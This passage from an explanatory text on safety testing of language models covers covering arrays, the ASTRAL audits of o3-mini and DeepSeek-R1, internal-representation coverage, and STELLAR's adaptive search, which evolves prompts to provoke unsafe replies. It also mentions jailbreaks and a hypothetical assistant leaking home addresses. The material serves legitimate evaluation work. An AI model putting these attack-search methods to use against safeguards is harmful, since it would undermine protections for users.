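The grid may not explain this result. ASTRAL's prompts imitated ones that had already worked, while the random prompts did not. Changing the content of the prompts while keeping the same grid also had a large effect. For Llama 2, adding web search raised the number of unsafe replies from 21 to 54. Isolating the effect of coverage would require comparing prompts that the same generator wrote with and without the grid.

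*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) later came closer to this by comparing ASTRAL with two other generators, one that chose combinations of features at random and one that covered four-way combinations. ASTRAL found more failures than both on only two of six models, and the three did about equally well on the rest. The other two generators used a larger set of features, so this comparison is not exact either, but it fits the modest advantage of covering arrays over random tests in ordinary software.

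### Testing o3-mini before release

In January 2025, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, the team behind ASTRAL, tested a pre-release beta of OpenAI's o3-mini. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) used 3,780 prompts from the earlier study and 6,300 new ones, 15 for each cell of the grid.

| Outcome | Tests | Confirmed unsafe by people |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked as a policy violation | 4,491 | not checked |
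| Judged safe | 5,438 | not checked |
| Judged unsafe | 122 | 79 |
| Judged unknown | 29 | 8 |
| Total | 10,080 | 87 |

Of the 87 confirmed failures, 33 concerned controversial topics and politics, 14 animal abuse, and 13 terrorism and organised crime. The political failures came mostly from the new prompts, of which each category had 450. Politics accounted for 29 of the 55 failures on these prompts. Many of the political prompts mentioned Donald Trump's pardons of people convicted over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The grid gave every category the same number of tests, so the high count for politics is not a result of asking more political questions. However, what counts as an unsafe answer about politics is open to dispute, and Arrieta and colleagues note that their verdicts may reflect Spanish attitudes, for example to gun ownership.

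The 87 failures are 0.9% of the tests, but this doesn't estimate how often o3-mini failed in use, because every prompt was an attempt to provoke an unsafe reply. The figure is also harder to interpret because the researchers suspect that a filter stopped the blocked prompts before they reached the model. If so, 45% of the tests measured the filter, and some cells of the grid may contain few tests of the model itself. This is a form of masking, and a tester should calculate coverage only from the tests that reached the system under test.

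A fixed grid makes it easy to give two models the same tests. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) ran 1,260 of the prompts on the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and confirmed 151 unsafe replies, compared with 15 for o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 ran without a filter, whereas OpenAI's system blocked 565 of the prompts. DeepSeek-R1 did worst on financial and property crime, which accounted for only two of o3-mini's 87 failures.

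OpenAI replaced o3-mini long ago, so the results are mainly useful as an example of the method. The same team does not appear to have published a similar study of a 2026 model. *STELLAR*, by another group, is the nearest successor.

ASTRAL's tests are single messages, so the grid omits most of what makes long inputs difficult. It varies phrasing in detail but leaves out eight of the ten factors in the running example: the operator's instruction, context length, position of the critical passage, source, language, earlier turns, modality and conflict between instructions. Crossing the grid with those eight factors at three levels each would take 420 × 3^8 = 2,755,620 tests.

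If there are no constraints, covering every triple of the eleven factors would take no more inputs than the original 1,260 prompts. The tester assigns the three levels of each added factor to the three prompts in each cell, one level per prompt, in a separate random order for each factor and cell. The chance that any triple is missing is then below 2%, and a quick check would reveal any gap. Writing 1,260 long inputs would take much more work than writing the short prompts.

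### Coverage inside the model

Input coverage depends on the tester's labels, and two inputs with different labels may look much the same to the model. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, published in February, measure coverage in the model's internal representations instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on 100 harmful prompts from known categories and record its hidden states, the numbers that its middle layers compute.
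2. Find the 64 directions along which these states vary most. Each direction stands for a concept. The prompts that score highest on one direction, for example, are about making weapons, and those on another are about self-harm.
3. Run the test prompts and measure how strongly each one activates each concept.
4. Calculate coverage in six ways, three for single concepts and three for combinations.

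One of the six measures is the share of concept pairs that at least one prompt activates together. With 64 concepts, there are 2,016 pairs. This measure resembles pairwise coverage of inputs but is weaker, because it counts only one of the four possible cases for each pair, the one where both concepts are active. A test set could reach 100% without including a prompt that activates one concept in a pair and leaves the other inactive.

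Wei and colleagues tried the measures on two benchmarks and three open 7-billion-parameter models. Adding harmless prompts to a test set raised the average of the six measures by 0.8% and 2.7% on the two benchmarks. Older measures, based on all of a network's neurons, rose by 22% and 43%, although the extra prompts tested nothing relevant to safety. Adding successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) raised the new measures by 7.7% and 17.9%, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for the same number of ordinary harmful prompts.

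On Qwen-2.5, even the plain test set covered nearly every pair of concepts, which left little room for a better test set to score higher on the pair measure. In another case, the prompt that activated the most pairs was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. The method also needs access to hidden states, which companies with closed models rarely provide, and it can miss any kind of harm absent from the 100 initial prompts.

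A test set can have high coverage of one kind and low coverage of the other. The plain prompts for Qwen-2.5 activated almost every pair of concepts but included no long documents. A 45-test array built around one hidden command covers every triple of surrounding conditions but may activate only a few concepts. For an open model, a tester could use internal coverage to choose a varied set of harmful requests and a covering array to choose the conditions around them.

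### Three claims a pass might support

A covering array supports the claim that the tests include every small combination in the input model. Concluding that there are no failures also requires the four premises discussed earlier.

To claim that failures in use are rarer than some rate, a tester instead needs a random sample of real inputs. If a share p of real inputs causes a failure, the chance that N independently sampled inputs all pass is (1 − p)^N. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/N, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of real inputs cause one. If one of the runs fails, the 95% upper bound rises to about 4.7/N.

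The bound can be calculated without a list of factors, but it holds only while the system is used in the same way. Many failures can still occur within it. At a million requests a day, a failure rate just under 0.1% means almost 1,000 failures a day. The bound does not apply to a covering array, because the array is not a sample of real inputs. Passing all 45 tests in an array therefore does not show that fewer than 3/45 of real inputs fail.

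The third claim a pass might support is that a determined adversary would find no failures. An adversary learns from each reply, so the test must also use earlier replies to choose later prompts. STELLAR starts with 20 random combinations of style, content and small errors, and a language model turns each into a prompt. A judge scores the replies for safety. The program then favours the combinations with the least safe replies, mixes their features, changes a few at random and repeats this for two hours. On six models, its tests produced failures at an average of about 2.2 times the rate of the best of three alternatives: ASTRAL, random tests and four-way combinations.

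Search finds more failures partly because it stays near those it has already found. When Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures by similarity, STELLAR found failures in 79–86% of the groups on four of the models, while random and four-way tests found failures in 88–92%. On GPT-5-Chat, the hardest model to make fail, STELLAR covered slightly more groups than the other methods. In a follow-up with more than a million tests, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues rewarded the search for moving away from earlier tests. The search then found fewer failures but more types.

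A search that finds no failures shows only that this particular search found none within its budget. There is no formula like 3/N that uses the length of the search to bound what a better attacker could do.

None of the three claims implies another. Suppose the document assistant must never reveal home addresses but has three faults:

| Condition that always causes a leak | Share of real inputs | Pairwise array | 3,000 real inputs | Attackers writing in English |
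|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned image in Swahili | 1 in 100,000 | finds it | 97% chance of missing it | miss it |
| Delivery note among the documents | 1 in 200 | misses it | find it | miss it |
| Elaborate story about a lost courier | almost none | misses it | miss it | find it |

The array finds the Swahili fault, however rare Swahili scans are in use, because modality and language are both factors. It misses the delivery notes because the input model has no factor for them, but a sample of 3,000 real inputs would contain about 15 of them. The attackers find the courier story by adjusting it after each refusal. They miss the other two faults because they never send a Swahili scan and have no reason to include an ordinary delivery note. An assistant with only one of these faults would probably pass two of the three tests.

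### Dividing a budget

With about 6,000 runs, a tester might divide them as follows.

| Use of the runs | Runs | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of the 81-test array, with new surrounding text each time | 405 | No triple in the input model causes a failure in 20% or more of runs wherever it appears |
| Random sample of real inputs | 3,000 | Fewer than 0.1% of inputs like these cause a failure |
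| Adaptive search | 2,000 | This search found nothing |
| Tracing the causes of about four failures | 560 | |

The first two results hold with 95% confidence if the judge is right. The array takes the smallest share because its size does not depend on how often a combination occurs in use. Doubling the random sample halves the upper bound on the failure rate, but the benefit of doubling the search is hard to predict.

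How to divide testing effort between adaptive search and sampling real inputs depends on the system. An agent that reads web pages and can spend money needs more adaptive search, because strangers have a reason to attack it. An internal tool for a few trusted employees needs less, which leaves more effort for a larger sample. Before launch there are no real inputs, so the tester has to sample from a pilot or the records of a similar product, and the bound then applies only to those inputs.

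It makes sense to run the array first, because the rows with the least safe replies can then replace some of the search's random starting points. Once real inputs arrive, the tester can label a sample of them, calculate the set-difference coverage, and add tests for the missing combinations, starting with those that affect the most users.
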